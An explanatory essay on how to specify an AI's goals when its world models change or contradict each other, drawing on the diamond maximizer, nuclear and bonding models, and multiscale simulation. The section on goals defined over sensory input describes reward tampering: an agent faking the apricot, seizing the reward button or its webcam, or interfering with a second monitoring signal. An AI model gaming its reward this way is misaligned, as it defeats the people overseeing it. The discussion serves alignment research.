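# Specifying values that hold across several incompatible scientific models of the world

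## What goes wrong when a goal is tied to one model of the world?

A model is a simplified description of part of the world that people or machines use to predict or explain it. A street map is a model of a town, and a weather forecast comes from a model of the atmosphere. Each model includes only some things, so a street map might show roads and junctions but not drains. The entities, properties and relations that exist according to a model make up its *ontology*.

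Physicists, chemists, biologists and climate scientists all use several models of the same phenomena, and some of those models rest on assumptions that cannot be true together. This is a problem for anyone giving a goal to an AI system that relies on such models. The designer has to state the goal in the terms of a model, and those terms may be missing or mean something different in other models the system uses.

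Decision theorists usually write a goal as a *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent, meaning anything that acts to achieve a goal, chooses the action with the highest average utility, given its uncertainty. Because a program can't take the world itself as input, the function is applied to a description of the world's state, written in the terms of the model that produced it. A goal about the outside world is therefore, in practice, a goal about the contents of some model of it.

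*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the agent's utility function takes that movement as its input. If the agent then adopts a quantum model, atoms are no longer fundamental, and the model may not refer to them at all, which would leave the utility function without an input. De Blanc calls it an *ontological crisis* when an agent's objective is stated in terms that its new model does not contain. The natural repair is *rebinding*, redefining those terms so that they refer to something in the new model. An agent with no model would avoid this problem, but it probably could not do much. *General agents need world models* proves that an agent able to achieve a diverse enough set of simple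 goals must have learned a model of its environment.

### The diamond maximizer

The best-known illustration is Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, a page that Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), an AI safety researcher, wrote for an online encyclopedia. The task is to specify a program that would, with vast computing power, create as much diamond as physically possible. Nobody wants such a machine, but its goal has an exact definition: the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. A failure to specify human values might come from their complexity alone, an explanation that does not apply to diamond. The simplest version of the problem also gives the agent unlimited computing power, puts its computer beyond the reach of the surrounding physics, and leaves out other agents like it.

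The usual starting point is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical idealization of an agent that learns about an unknown environment while acting in it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, give its formula:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

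Each $q$ on the right is a computer program that represents one hypothesis about the environment. It takes the agent's actions $a$ and outputs observations $o$ and rewards $r$. ($U$ is the machine that runs the programs, not a utility function.) Programs whose output disagrees with what the agent has already seen are excluded. Each of the others gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. The square bracket is the sum of the rewards from the present step $k$ to the last step $m$. The alternating maxima and sums pick the action at every step that is best on average over what the agent might observe.

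A designer who wants diamonds would have to replace the square bracket with a count of diamonds, but the formula provides no way to compute one. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* attributes this to AIXI treating its hypotheses as black boxes. The designer understands a program's outputs, since they have to match the bits that arrive from, say, a webcam, but doesn't know how the program works inside. One program might simulate every atom in an unknown format. Another might predict the webcam well because it simulates a whole universe in which an advanced civilization evolves and acquires a motive to predict the webcam's bits. To count real diamonds using that program, the utility function would have to decode the simulated universe, locate the civilization, and depend on its members having worked out how much diamond exists outside the simulation.

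Suppose the designer lives around 1900, knows about atoms but not about nuclei, and lets the agent consider only hypotheses in a readable format. AIXI-atomic is AIXI with its hypotheses restricted to simulated universes of indivisible classical atoms. In *Ontology identification*, a technical tutorial on the same problem, these universes hold up to 10^100 particles spread over up to 10^50 light-years. Each carbon atom is represented as an object of type 6 with a list of its bonding partners, and the utility function counts the type-6 objects whose list consists of exactly four other type-6 objects. A fixed rule converts simulated photons that strike the webcam into predicted webcam data, so the agent can test each hypothesis against experience. The thought experiment also gives the designer patched physical laws that reproduce every phenomenon the designer has observed, including those that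 real classical physics got wrong.

Then the agent receives evidence of nuclear and quantum physics. Human physicists responded to such evidence by changing their ontology, and came to describe a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and some electrons around it. AIXI-atomic cannot do this, because none of its hypotheses contains a nucleus, so it has to explain the data with classical atoms alone. But classical atoms can make up a computer that simulates quantum physics. The agent can therefore consider the hypothesis that an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, is simulating a quantum universe and sending the results to the webcam. This hypothesis predicts the experiments in detail, and it is probably far shorter than an atomic theory with a special exception for every anomalous reading, so the agent assigns it nearly all of its probability. This is the correct inference from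 the hypotheses that the designer allowed, even though it looks silly from outside.

In this picture, the diamonds in our mines and laboratories are patterns in a computer's memory. They are not type-6 objects, so the utility function does not count them. It counts only diamond in the imagined outer world that contains the computer, and the agent chooses its actions for their expected effect there. Nobody has a clear idea how the agent would behave.

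Adding quantum universes to the hypotheses, with a utility of zero wherever the function finds no carbon, does not help. Write $A$ for the atomic universes, $Q$ for the quantum ones and $c$ for the constant utility of the latter. The expected utility of an action $a$ is

$$\sum_{h \in A} P(h)\,U(h,a) \;+\; c\sum_{h \in Q} P(h).$$

The right-hand term is the same for every action, so it cannot affect which action is best. Even if the agent gives quantum universes a probability of 99.9999 percent, its choices depend entirely on the remaining millionth. Arbital describes this with an exact metaphor, saying that AIXI-atomic cares only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon.

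A designer today would avoid this particular accident by writing quantum fields into the ontology. But physicists have known about quantum fields for only about a century, and something else may lie beneath them. The same failure can also happen when a learning system reorganizes its internal model just to compute faster, because the designer, who had located "carbon" in the old version, then has to find it again. *Ontology identification* points out that this would probably happen long before any system discovered new physics.

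### Goals defined on sensory input

The set of inputs an agent can receive is a part of its ontology that survives every change of model. AIXI maximizes the numbers in its reward channel, so its goal is the same whether the world consists of atoms or of fields, and it never has an ontological crisis. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to a wider class of utility functions, which assign a value to each possible history of interaction between the agent and its environment. These functions allow many more goals than a sum of rewards does, but they are still defined entirely in terms of the agent's own actions and percepts.

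The drawback of defining a goal over an agent's inputs is that people rarely want a particular input. Arbital's *Environmental goals* gives the example of an agent that should put one apricot on a plate. A human observer watches the room through a camera and presses a reward button on seeing an apricot there. This works as long as putting a real apricot on the plate is the only effective way to get the reward. A more capable agent could make fakes that fool the observer, take over the button, alter the connection between the button and its own input, or seize the input channel. Likewise, an AIXI agent whose goal was to receive pictures of diamonds would do well to take control of its webcam.

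The same page contains a formal version. Let $E_1$ represent whether the apricot is on the plate, and let $R$ be the reward signal. $E_1$ is a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain observations. In training, the designer restricts the agent's actions so that $R$ always equals $E_1$. When the designer later lifts the restrictions, some of the new actions produce $R$ without $E_1$, and do so more easily than putting a real apricot on the plate. A learner trained on $R$ would presumably switch to the easier route, though Arbital presents this as an untested prediction. Adding a second signal that reports interference with the first doesn't solve the problem, because a sufficiently capable agent could interfere with that one too. This behavior is usually called reward tampering. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) classifies it as a kind of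 goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that looks correct in training but proves wrong in use.

For some tasks, the signal and the goal coincide. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) gives the example of proving a precisely stated theorem, where the goal is a valid proof and a sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs. The checker's signal is then sufficient, so long as the system cannot tamper with the checker. No such checker exists for a room's temperature or the state of a forest. De Blanc rejects the reward-channel approach because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes in the world that the builders care about. The designer therefore still has to specify goals about the world, which requires a model of it.

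### Does the agent ever leave its model?

One could object that AIXI-atomic never has an ontological crisis, because its utility function and its prior (the probabilities it starts from) use the same ontology, which it has no way to abandon. Given strange evidence, it either becomes more and more confused or, if its hypotheses are rich enough, models that evidence in terms of its original ontology. Its utility function applies unchanged in both cases. De Blanc's agent, by contrast, does replace one ontology with another.

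The two agents fail in different ways. De Blanc's agent cannot evaluate its goal until it has a translation, whereas AIXI-atomic can always evaluate its goal and will pursue it competently, even though the goal no longer has anything to do with the diamonds its designer had in mind. The second failure is arguably worse for the designer, because the agent never stops or detects that anything is wrong.

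A commenter on Arbital's page complained more broadly that the whole problem is an artifact of the diamond example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write a model of the world by hand and point to the diamond in it, which the commenter considered a dead end for any realistic goal. A system that had learned what the word "programmer" refers to could presumably use the same learning to work out what it refers to under new physics. The complaint has held up in one respect, since nobody writes the ontology of a large AI system by hand any more. But a learned concept still has to pick out the right things after the model changes, and the commenter granted that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a genuine problem. Rebinding can also force a choice about disputed cases, such as whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, and this part of the difficulty is not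 technical.

### Replacement and coexistence

In all these examples, a better model replaces a worse one. A realistic agent has a different problem well before that happens, because it lacks the computing power to use its most detailed model for everything. Arbital describes an agent that thinks in terms of wings for aerodynamics, atoms for chemistry, and nuclei for nuclear engineering. It knows that wings consist of atoms but does not represent them that way. Arbital calls this a *multi-level map*. A University of Tartu thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), treats ontology identification as an umbrella term for many problems that need different methods, and changes in level of detail are one broad category of them.

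Multi-level maps might even help when a new model replaces an old one. If an agent already has a high-level concept of diamond, "that sparkly hard stuff", linked down to carbon atoms, then the discovery of nuclei might only require a new link at the bottom. The designer could tell the agent to value whatever the high-level concept turns out to connect to. But when the Arbital page appeared in the mid-2010s, nobody had proposed a formalism for probability theory over multi-level maps, or even guessed at one that assumed infinite computing power. According to the page, a prior over models with just two levels, and some meaningful way to switch between them, would have been major progress.

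Demski and Garrabrant describe much the same gap a few years later. They consider an agent that has several probabilistic models of the world, some more accurate than others. Because its processing power is limited, the agent must rely mostly on the less accurate models and decide when to switch to a better one. The levels do not line up perfectly, so the agent has to translate between them, and they may seriously contradict one another. A contradiction may be harmless, since high-level models are approximations, or it may mean that one of the models needs revision. They also observe that everything humans value seems to exist only in high-level models, which is why people keep their values when their underlying theory of physics changes. They leave open what happens to values when the high-level models themselves change.

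They list multi-level modeling and ontological crises as separate open problems, and the difference matters when specifying a goal. When one model replaces another, the agent knows which is better, so it only has to translate its goal into the new model once and can then discard the old one. When conflicting models stay in use together, the goal has to make sense in all of them. For example, an engineer treats water as a continuous fluid to size a pipe and as a collection of molecules to explain why salt dissolves in it. If one model ranks plan A above plan B and the other reverses the order, the utility function alone does not determine which plan to choose. An agent that could choose its model after seeing the rankings could, much like the agent with the webcam, improve its score by changing the description instead of the world.

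De Blanc allows for an agent with a probability distribution over many ontologies, and proposes translating the utility function into each of them. But such a distribution treats the ontologies as competing candidates for the truth. It does not cover an engineer who knows that water is not continuous and still uses the fluid model because it lets her choose the right pipe.

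## In what sense are the best scientific models incompatible?

Scientific models are *inconsistent* when they describe the same thing but their assumptions cannot all be true together. An engineer can treat water as a continuous fluid because its molecules are tiny compared with her pipe, so she can average over them, and physicists can derive the fluid equations from the molecular picture as an approximation. Other inconsistent models have no such simple explanation for why they work. The standard hard case is the atomic nucleus, of which physicists have over 30 models. The philosopher Margaret Morrison argued in 2011 that each model's assumptions conflict with fundamental claims of the others. Collin Rice discusses her argument in *Understanding Perspectivism* (eds. Massimi and McCoy, 2020).

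### The nucleus as a drop and as a set of shells

A nucleus consists of protons and neutrons, which physicists call nucleons. Its binding energy is the energy needed to pull them all apart, usually given in MeV (millions of electronvolts). The liquid drop model treats the nucleus as a drop of dense, incompressible fluid whose particles attract their neighbors strongly. The model dates from work by Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in 1935 and by Hans Bethe and Robert Bacher in 1936, and Heyde (2013) traces the theory of nuclear fission back to it. If a drop stretches far enough, the electrical repulsion between its two ends overcomes its surface tension, and it splits.

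The model also yields the semi-empirical mass formula, which gives the binding energy $B$ of a nucleus with $Z$ protons, $N$ neutrons and $A = Z + N$ nucleons in all:

$$B = a_V A - a_S A^{2/3} - a_C \frac{Z^2}{A^{1/3}} - a_A \frac{(N-Z)^2}{A} + \delta$$

The $a_V$ term grows with the number of nucleons because each one binds only to its neighbors. The $a_S$ term corrects for nucleons at the surface, which have fewer neighbors. The $a_C$ term accounts for the electrical repulsion among the protons, and the $a_A$ term lowers the binding energy when the numbers of protons and neutrons differ. The small pairing term $\delta$ equals $+a_P/\sqrt{A}$ if $Z$ and $N$ are both even, $-a_P/\sqrt{A}$ if both are odd, and zero otherwise. Physicists fit the coefficients to measured masses, which is why the formula is called semi-empirical. One textbook set, in MeV, is $a_V = 15.75$, $a_S = 17.8$, $a_C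 = 0.711$, $a_A = 23.7$ and $a_P = 11.18$.

For lead-208, with 82 protons and 126 neutrons, the five terms add up to

$$B = 3276.0 - 624.9 - 806.9 - 220.6 + 0.8 = 1624.4 \text{ MeV}.$$

The measured binding energy of lead-208 is 1636.4 MeV, which is 12 MeV more than the liquid-drop formula predicts. An error of under one percent is impressive for a formula that doesn't model individual nucleons, but 12 MeV is large compared with the errors for other nuclei. With the same coefficients, the formula is off by 1.7 MeV for iron-56 and 2.5 MeV for uranium-238.

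The discrepancy is clearer in the energy it takes to remove a single neutron. According to the formula, this energy is 6.9 MeV for lead-208 and 5.2 MeV for lead-209, which has one more neutron. The measured values are 7.4 and 3.9 MeV, so the 127th neutron is much more loosely bound than the 126th. The formula predicts only about half of this drop, and nearly all of the predicted drop comes from the pairing term.

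The numbers 82 and 126 are both *magic numbers* (2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126), at which nuclei are unusually stable. According to FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Shell model*, modeling the nucleus as a classical liquid cannot explain the stability, spin, magnetic moments or gamma decay of individual nuclei.

In Maria Goeppert Mayer and Hans Jensen's shell model, each nucleon moves almost independently in a common potential, an average force field that all the nucleons produce. Berkeley Lab's *Theoretical Models* explains that nucleons fill the energy levels from the lowest upward because the Pauli exclusion principle prevents two identical nucleons from occupying the same state. Protons and neutrons have separate levels. At a magic number, all the levels below a large energy gap are full, so the next nucleon has to go above the gap, where it binds weakly.

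The magic numbers then follow from counting. In the simplest smooth potential, a harmonic oscillator, successive shells hold 2, 6, 12, 20, 30 and 42 nucleons, which gives running totals of 2, 8, 20, 40, 70 and 112. Only the first three are magic. Goeppert Mayer and Jensen added a strong coupling between each nucleon's spin and its orbital motion. From the fourth shell onward, this coupling lowers the energy of the states with the most angular momentum enough to change where the gaps fall. In successive shells, the lowered states hold 8, 10, 12 and 14 nucleons, and adding these to the totals for the shells below gives 20 + 8 = 28, 40 + 10 = 50, 70 + 12 = 82 and 112 + 14 = 126.

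In the liquid drop model, nucleons interact strongly with their neighbors, while in the shell model they orbit almost undisturbed. The exclusion principle explains part of this difference. In a nucleus at its lowest energy, most collisions would have to knock nucleons into states that other nucleons already occupy, which the principle forbids, so strongly interacting particles can move as if they were nearly free. But one model still describes the nucleus as a fluid with a surface and the other as a set of orbits. Unified models attempt to include both kinds of behavior, and Berkeley Lab presents the shell model and the collective model, which extends the liquid drop model, as opposite extremes that unified models have to span.

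### What counts as a bond?

The diamond maximizer counts carbon atoms with covalent bonds to exactly four others, but chemists have several theories of what a covalent bond is.

In valence bond theory, a bond is a pair of electrons shared by two neighboring atoms. In molecular orbital theory, electrons occupy orbitals that can extend over the whole molecule, so a pair of electrons need not belong to two particular atoms. In the quantum theory of atoms in molecules, two atoms are bonded if a ridge of high electron density runs from one nucleus to the other. Methane, a carbon atom surrounded by four hydrogen atoms, shows why chemists keep more than one of these theories. Four identical electron-pair bonds explain its symmetrical shape. But removing a bonding electron takes about 14 or about 23 electronvolts, depending on the electron. Molecular orbital theory directly predicts two such energies,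 while four identical bonds suggest only one.

Philosophers of chemistry have asked what, if anything, the theories have in common. *Quantum mechanics and the chemical bond* (2022) summarizes Robin Hendry's distinction between two conceptions of the bond. The structural conception starts from the role bonds play in chemical explanations and looks for whatever in the molecule plays that role. The energetic conception treats facts about bonding as facts about the stability of the whole molecule. Weisberg (2007), in *Challenges to the Structural Conception of Chemical Bonding*, tested the structural conception against a range of molecular models. If bonds are regions of electron density that lie between particular atoms and hold them together, such regions should appear in the better models as well as the crude ones. He found that key parts of this picture are missing from all but the simplest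 quantum mechanical models. Scerri (2022), in *A commentary on Weisberg's critique of the 'structural conception' of chemical bonding*, points out that the feature that does persist is the delocalization of electrons, their tendency to spread out. Ball (2011), in *Beyond the bond*, calls the bond "a convenient fiction", though one that chemistry depends on.

The disagreement can change the diamond maximizer's count. In the smallest propellane, a highly strained hydrocarbon, the two central carbon atoms are attached to the same three carbon neighbors. Density analysis shows a ridge of electron density between the central atoms, so by that method each has four bonds to carbon. But subtracting the density of separate atoms from that of the molecule shows no build-up of electrons between the two, so someone who expects a bond to consist of such a build-up would count three. Although all the theories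 give four for an atom deep inside an ordinary diamond, an agent looking for the easiest way to raise its count might well look among the materials on which they differ.

In *Structure as Abstraction*, Hendry (2016) distinguishes bond structure from geometrical structure and argues that neither reduces to the other. This suggests defining diamond differently, as carbon atoms that each have four carbon neighbors about 0.154 nanometers away at the corners of a tetrahedron. This definition needs no theory of bonding, but it needs a tolerance because atoms vibrate. Hendry also argues that a substance's structure depends on the scale of energy, time and length at which someone describes it, so the designer would have to choose a scale too.

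### Four kinds of conflict

Lisciandra and Korbmacher (2021), in *Multiple models, one explanation*, call two models factually inconsistent if they share their main assumptions but differ in their starting conditions or parameters, as when climate scientists run one simulation from many initial states. Models are conceptually inconsistent if they rest on incompatible accounts of the main mechanism. They consider conflicts between mere simplifications relatively harmless. Someone who has to state a goal will find it more useful to sort conflicts by their effect on the goal, which gives four kinds. A model's *domain of validity* is the range of conditions in which its errors stay acceptably small, and an *observable* is a measurable quantity that different models predict.

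| Kind of conflict | Example | Effect on a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Different idealizations | A pendulum with a weightless cord, and one with a heavy cord | The valued quantity is slightly wrong, by an amount that scientists can estimate |
| Contradictory claims about what exists | A nucleus with a fluid surface, and one with separate orbits | A term in the goal has no counterpart in the other model, or has a different one |
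| Different domains of validity | Continuous water in a pipe, and molecules around a grain of salt | The goal becomes unreliable once conditions leave the range of the model that defines it |
| Different predictions for the same observable | Two climate models that give different warming for the same emissions | The models can rank the agent's plans differently |

A single pair of models can conflict in several of these ways. The liquid drop and shell models make contradictory claims about what exists, work best for different properties, and lead to different expectations about the 127th neutron in lead. But these conflicts can also occur separately. Valence bond theory and molecular orbital theory arrive at the same energies if chemists complete both calculations. A goal about a molecule's energy would then be the same in either theory, while a goal about its bonds might not be. Two runs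 of one climate simulation can predict different weather even though they share the same ontology.

A simplification is an idealization rather than a claim about what exists if scientists can remove it step by step and the model's predictions improve as they do. The weightless cord passes this test, but according to Morrison the assumptions of the nuclear models fail it, because each model typically can't produce its results without the assumptions that contradict the other models.

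### What could a value refer to?

Scientific realists take the success of a theory as evidence that it is at least approximately true. The nuclear models are a problem for this view, because the success of the liquid drop model would be evidence that the nucleus is a fluid, while the success of the shell model would be evidence that its protons and neutrons move in orbits. Morrison concludes that we can't infer truth from success here, and that physicists can treat the models only as instruments for prediction. If so, a value could refer to the outputs of a nuclear model, such as the energy released by fission, but not to anything in its ontology. This may be too pessimistic, as the models' ontologies partly agree. Lead-208 has 82 protons and 126 neutrons in both models, so a goal about the number of protons would still make sense after a switch from one to the other.

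Ronald Giere proposed *perspectivism* to keep some realism while accepting the variety of models. He compared models to color vision, which depends on both the world and the eye. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science* describes one of his examples, brain imaging. A CAT scan uses X-rays and shows the brain's structure, a PET scan uses gamma rays and shows its activity, and each is a genuine but partial view of the same brain. For Giere, truth claims are always relative to a perspective. A value would therefore have to name its perspective, as in "diamond according to molecular orbital theory". Such a value is well defined, but an agent that uses three theories of the chemical bond would have three goals, and Giere leaves no neutral standpoint from which to weigh them. Morrison objected that in the nuclear case perspectivism is "simply a re-branded version of instrumentalism".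 Brain scans show different properties that one brain can have at once, whereas no nucleus can be both a classical fluid and a quantum system of orbits.

#### Dispositions and processes

Chakravartty (2010), in *Perspectivism, inconsistent models, and contrastive explanation*, argues that inconsistent models can still reveal facts that hold from every perspective. For example, salt dissolves in water unless the water is already saturated. These two behaviors are consistent because salt has a *disposition*, a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. He applies the same reasoning to water, which behaves like a continuous medium in some circumstances and like a collection of particles in others. The question "What is water?" is therefore implicitly about which of its dispositions matter in one set of circumstances rather than another. The answers differ between contexts,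 but they are all true together.

If Chakravartty is right, a value could refer to dispositions, meaning what things do in stated conditions. A designer might ask for water that nourishes plants and dissolves salt, and leave open what water ultimately is. The designer also doesn't need to know what underlies a disposition. Chakravartty's example is light, whose wave-like effects on instruments are well-established experimental facts whether or not anyone can explain them. But if the goal mentions only how an object affects a camera, a convincing fake would also meet it, and the agent is back to pursuing a goal about its own input. Also specifying how the object burns, conducts heat and resists scratching would rule out more fakes.

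The dispositional reply works best when the models apply to different circumstances. Lisciandra and Korbmacher call such solutions a mosaic, in which each model covers its own part, and they point out that this does not help when several models address the same aspect of the same system in the same context. Their main example is forecasting weather and climate with many models at once. The lead nucleus is another example, because removing a neutron from lead-209 takes a single definite amount of energy, and no difference in circumstances makes both 5.2 and 3.9 MeV correct.

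A related proposal, process realism, is specific to nuclear models. According to this view, the liquid drop and shell models contradict each other about things, such as the nucleus, its internal structure and the nucleons, but are consistent about processes, such as fission, scattering, excitation and decay. The argument is that an experimenter sends something into a nucleus and detects what comes out, and whatever happens in between is part of the experiment. Belief in those processes therefore rests on the experiment alone, while belief in a fluid or in orbits requires further inferences that the experiment doesn't support.

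For process realists, it would be safest to value events and changes. That suits a goal such as preventing a nuclear explosion, but it suits diamonds less well, since people who want a diamond usually want the object rather than anything that happens to it. Things and processes may also be hard to separate, because a model can affect which process someone thinks is occurring. In the drop model, fission is the stretching of a surface until it breaks, while in the shell model it is a rearrangement of nucleons among levels. The two descriptions agree on the fragments and the energy, so a goal about fission would be safest if it mentioned only those.

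#### How much pluralism?

Massimi (2018), in *Perspectival modeling*, questions the premise that every model is supposed to map onto the essential properties of its target. Inconsistent models lead to a contradiction about the world only if this premise holds for each of them. Some models are instead used to explore what might exist. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, use many incompatible models of hypothetical particles to work out which possibilities the data exclude. An agent should not attach value to an entity merely because an exploratory model contains it. However, Massimi intends the account for areas that are still open to discovery, so it does not cover the liquid drop model, which is not used to find out whether nuclei exist.

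*Perspectival Realism by Michela Massimi*, a review of her 2022 book, describes how mineralogists, chemists and meteorite researchers each contributed evidence about how common the various isotopes are, and together found a stable pattern of abundances throughout the universe. Models of the nucleus then help explain why some nuclei are stable and others are not. A value that referred to a pattern several sciences had found independently would not depend on any one of their models.

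*Model pluralism* is the view that science needs several models of the same phenomenon and that no single model can replace them all. *Model Pluralism* (Veit, 2019) distinguishes several grades of this view. Weak pluralism holds only that different phenomena need different models. Weakly moderate pluralism adds that different aspects of one phenomenon need different models. Moderate pluralism holds that at least one aspect of some phenomenon needs several models by itself. Strong pluralism, which Veit defends, holds that almost any aspect does.

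The nucleus suggests that weakly moderate pluralism is not the whole truth. Binding energy is a single aspect of a nucleus, yet the simple models explain it only in combination, with the drop model giving the broad trend and the shell model giving the departures at magic numbers. So even without the strong thesis, a designer cannot count on having one model for each valued quantity, with no competing answers about it. The strong thesis is harder to establish. Much of Veit's discussion concerns economics, which relies unusually heavily on simple models, and some aspects of a nucleus, such as its number of protons, hardly seem to need several.

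#### Behavior and structure that models share

In physics, very different systems belong to the same *universality class* if they show the same large-scale behavior regardless of their physical details. For example, some fluids and magnets follow the same mathematical laws near their critical points. Rice's chapter in Massimi and McCoy's collection extends the idea to models. A model may misdescribe the parts of its target and still belong to a universality class with it, so that both respond alike to certain changes. Scientists can then learn from the model what would happen if conditions were different, without believing its account of what exists. Because one real system can belong to many overlapping classes, inconsistent models of it can each supply some of these truths.

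A value could then refer to patterns of dependence, such as how a nucleus's stability changes as neutrons are added, which don't require the models to share a list of entities. But it is hard to know which patterns to trust. For critical points, physicists have mathematical methods that show which details are irrelevant. For nuclei, Rice only suggests that the liquid drop might share one class with real nuclei and the shell model another. The liquid drop model should be able to predict what would happen if a nucleus had one more neutron, and its mass formula does this fairly well for most nuclei but badly for lead-208. An agent that relied on the model's patterns would need to know in advance where they fail.

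Lisciandra and Korbmacher look for agreement that people can check on paper. Their case is international trade. Some economists explain trade by differences in technology between countries, and assume perfect competition and constant returns to scale. Others explain it by the advantages of specializing, and assume monopolistic competition and economies of scale. These accounts of the main mechanism are incompatible, yet economists have derived equations of the same form from both:

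$$X_{ij} = \frac{X_i X_j}{X_w}\left(\frac{d_{ij}}{\Pi_i P_j}\right)^{\chi}$$

Here $X_{ij}$ is the trade flow from country $i$ to country $j$, $X_i$ and $X_j$ are the sizes of their economies, $X_w$ is the size of the world economy, and $d_{ij}$ is the cost of trading between them. The terms $\Pi_i$ and $P_j$ measure how easily each country can trade with the world as a whole. The exponent $\chi$ is negative, so higher costs mean less trade. In the specialization model, $\chi$ depends on how readily consumers substitute one good for another, and in the technology model it depends on how much productivity varies. Economists call these gravity equations because trade increases with the sizes of the two economies and decreases with the distance between them, as gravity does with mass and distance.

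This shared structure also includes something people value, the gains from trade. In 2012 Costas Arkolakis and colleagues showed that, for a large class of trade models including these two, the same gravity parameters imply the same gains. An agent whose goal was to increase those gains could use either model without first deciding why countries trade. Of all the proposals, this one comes closest to defining a value in terms of something that inconsistent models demonstrably share, and it doesn't require the models to contain the same entities.

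This result holds only under certain background assumptions, though, and somebody had to prove it for this particular family of models. Lisciandra and Korbmacher also stress that they are explaining how the models can provide the same information, not arguing that the information is true, so all the models could share a mistake. Nor do they offer a comparable structure for the nucleus, where Morrison's point that the conflicting assumptions are indispensable remains a serious obstacle. Nuclear physicists who need the mass of a heavy nucleus often add a shell correction to the energy of a liquid drop, although neither picture by itself justifies the sum.

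## How do scientists combine models that contradict each other?

Nuclear physicists combine two models in one number when they add a shell correction to the liquid drop model. Materials scientists go further and run contradictory models side by side in a *multiscale model*, a simulation that joins models of different size or time scales. *Handshaking Your Way to the Top* (Winsberg, 2006) drew philosophers' attention to one that simulates a crack spreading through silicon.

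### Three models of one crack

The easiest way to join models is to run them one after another. In the 1980s Clementi and coworkers used quantum mechanics to calculate the forces between several water molecules and fitted a simple formula to the results. They used this formula to simulate many molecules and calculate the viscosity of water. They then put the viscosity into a fluid model that predicted tidal circulation in Buzzards Bay, Massachusetts. The models in such a chain can make incompatible assumptions about what water is, because only a few numbers pass from each to the next.

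A crack is harder to simulate because the models have to run at the same time. The pull on the whole slab determines how far the bonds at the crack's tip stretch, and each bond that breaks changes the strain elsewhere. Abraham, Broughton and colleagues (1998), in *Spanning the Length Scales in Dynamic Simulation*, joined three models. Far from the crack, they treated silicon as a continuous elastic material without atoms and calculated how far each point of a mesh moves. Around the crack, they used molecular dynamics, which treats atoms as points that obey Newton's laws and calculates the forces between them with a formula fitted to experimental data. At the tip, they used tight binding, a fast approximate form of quantum mechanics that includes the electrons.

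None of these models was enough on its own. The elastic model treats the material as continuous, with no smallest length, so it has no natural way to represent the material breaking. The fitted formula may be unreliable when bonds break. The quantum calculation would be far too slow for the whole slab because its running time grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so ten times as many atoms take about a thousand times as long. The modelers therefore used it for only about 280 atoms. They simulated 1,032,192 atoms classically and gave each of the two elastic regions 258,048 mesh points.

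To make one system out of the three, they defined a single total energy:

$$H = H_{FE} + H_{FE/MD} + H_{MD} + H_{MD/TB} + H_{TB}$$

FE stands for finite elements (the mesh method), MD for molecular dynamics and TB for tight binding. The two terms with a slash cover the *handshake* regions, where neighboring models overlap. The force on each atom or mesh point depends on how the total energy changes when that atom or point moves. The program calculates all the forces, moves everything forward by one small time step, and repeats. Atoms and mesh points near a border contribute to energy terms from both sides, so movement in one model immediately produces forces in the other.

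At the outer border, the mesh becomes finer until its points coincide with the positions of atoms in a perfect crystal. Abraham and colleagues call it "academic" whether these points represent atoms or mesh points. Mesh cells in the handshake region and interatomic forces that cross the border count at half weight, so the energy in this region is the average of the two descriptions. If both counted fully, the program would count the stretching of this region twice.

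The inner border needs a different method. Cutting a small cluster out of a crystal leaves broken bonds at its edge, and the electrons in them would behave unlike any in the real slab. The modelers therefore attached an imaginary atom to each cut bond. They called it a *silogen*, because it is a kind of silicon that forms only one bond, as hydrogen does. They adjusted its properties so that no charge would flow to or from it. Each silogen has exactly the same position in the quantum model as an ordinary silicon atom has in the classical one. The program takes the energy of the bonds on one side from the quantum model and on the other side from the classical one, and it has to account for every bond.

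In the simulation, the slab failed at the notch when it had stretched by about 1.5 percent, and two crack tips accelerated to 2,770 meters per second. Only one tip had a quantum region, but both advanced almost identically. Stress waves also crossed the outer border without visible reflection. The modelers concluded that the handshakes were reliable. However, the test shows little about borders between models that make conflicting predictions, because the modelers had made sure that all three models had the same elastic constants, and the classical and quantum models predict similar stiffness for silicon almost until the crystal becomes unstable.

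Winsberg argued that empirically determined algorithms, rather than part-whole relations, connect the component models. Bursten (2016), in *Multiscale Modeling in Nanoscience*, replies that he overlooks the different ways in which modelers develop these algorithms. She distinguishes two modes of handshaking in the silicon crack simulation and explains them by the behavior that dominates at each scale, which limits how modelers can combine the models. At the outer border, elastic stretching dominates on both sides, and both models include positions and a stretching energy that the program can average. At the inner border, electrons matter on one side, but the model on the other side leaves them out, so the modelers had to invent something to fill the gap. A goal about energy could therefore use averaging, while a goal about electrons would need a stand-in wherever the classical model takes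 over.

### The tyranny of scales

Cracks are one case of the *tyranny of scales*, a phrase usually traced to a 2006 report by a US National Science Foundation panel. *Taming the tyranny of scales* (Bokulich 2021) identifies three components: the phenomenon spans a wide range of scales, different entities and processes dominate at different scales, and the scales affect one another. On a sandy coast, waves move grains within seconds and form ripples within hours, while sandbars form over days and the coastline over years to millennia. The coastline also affects where sandbars form, and the sandbars affect the ripples.

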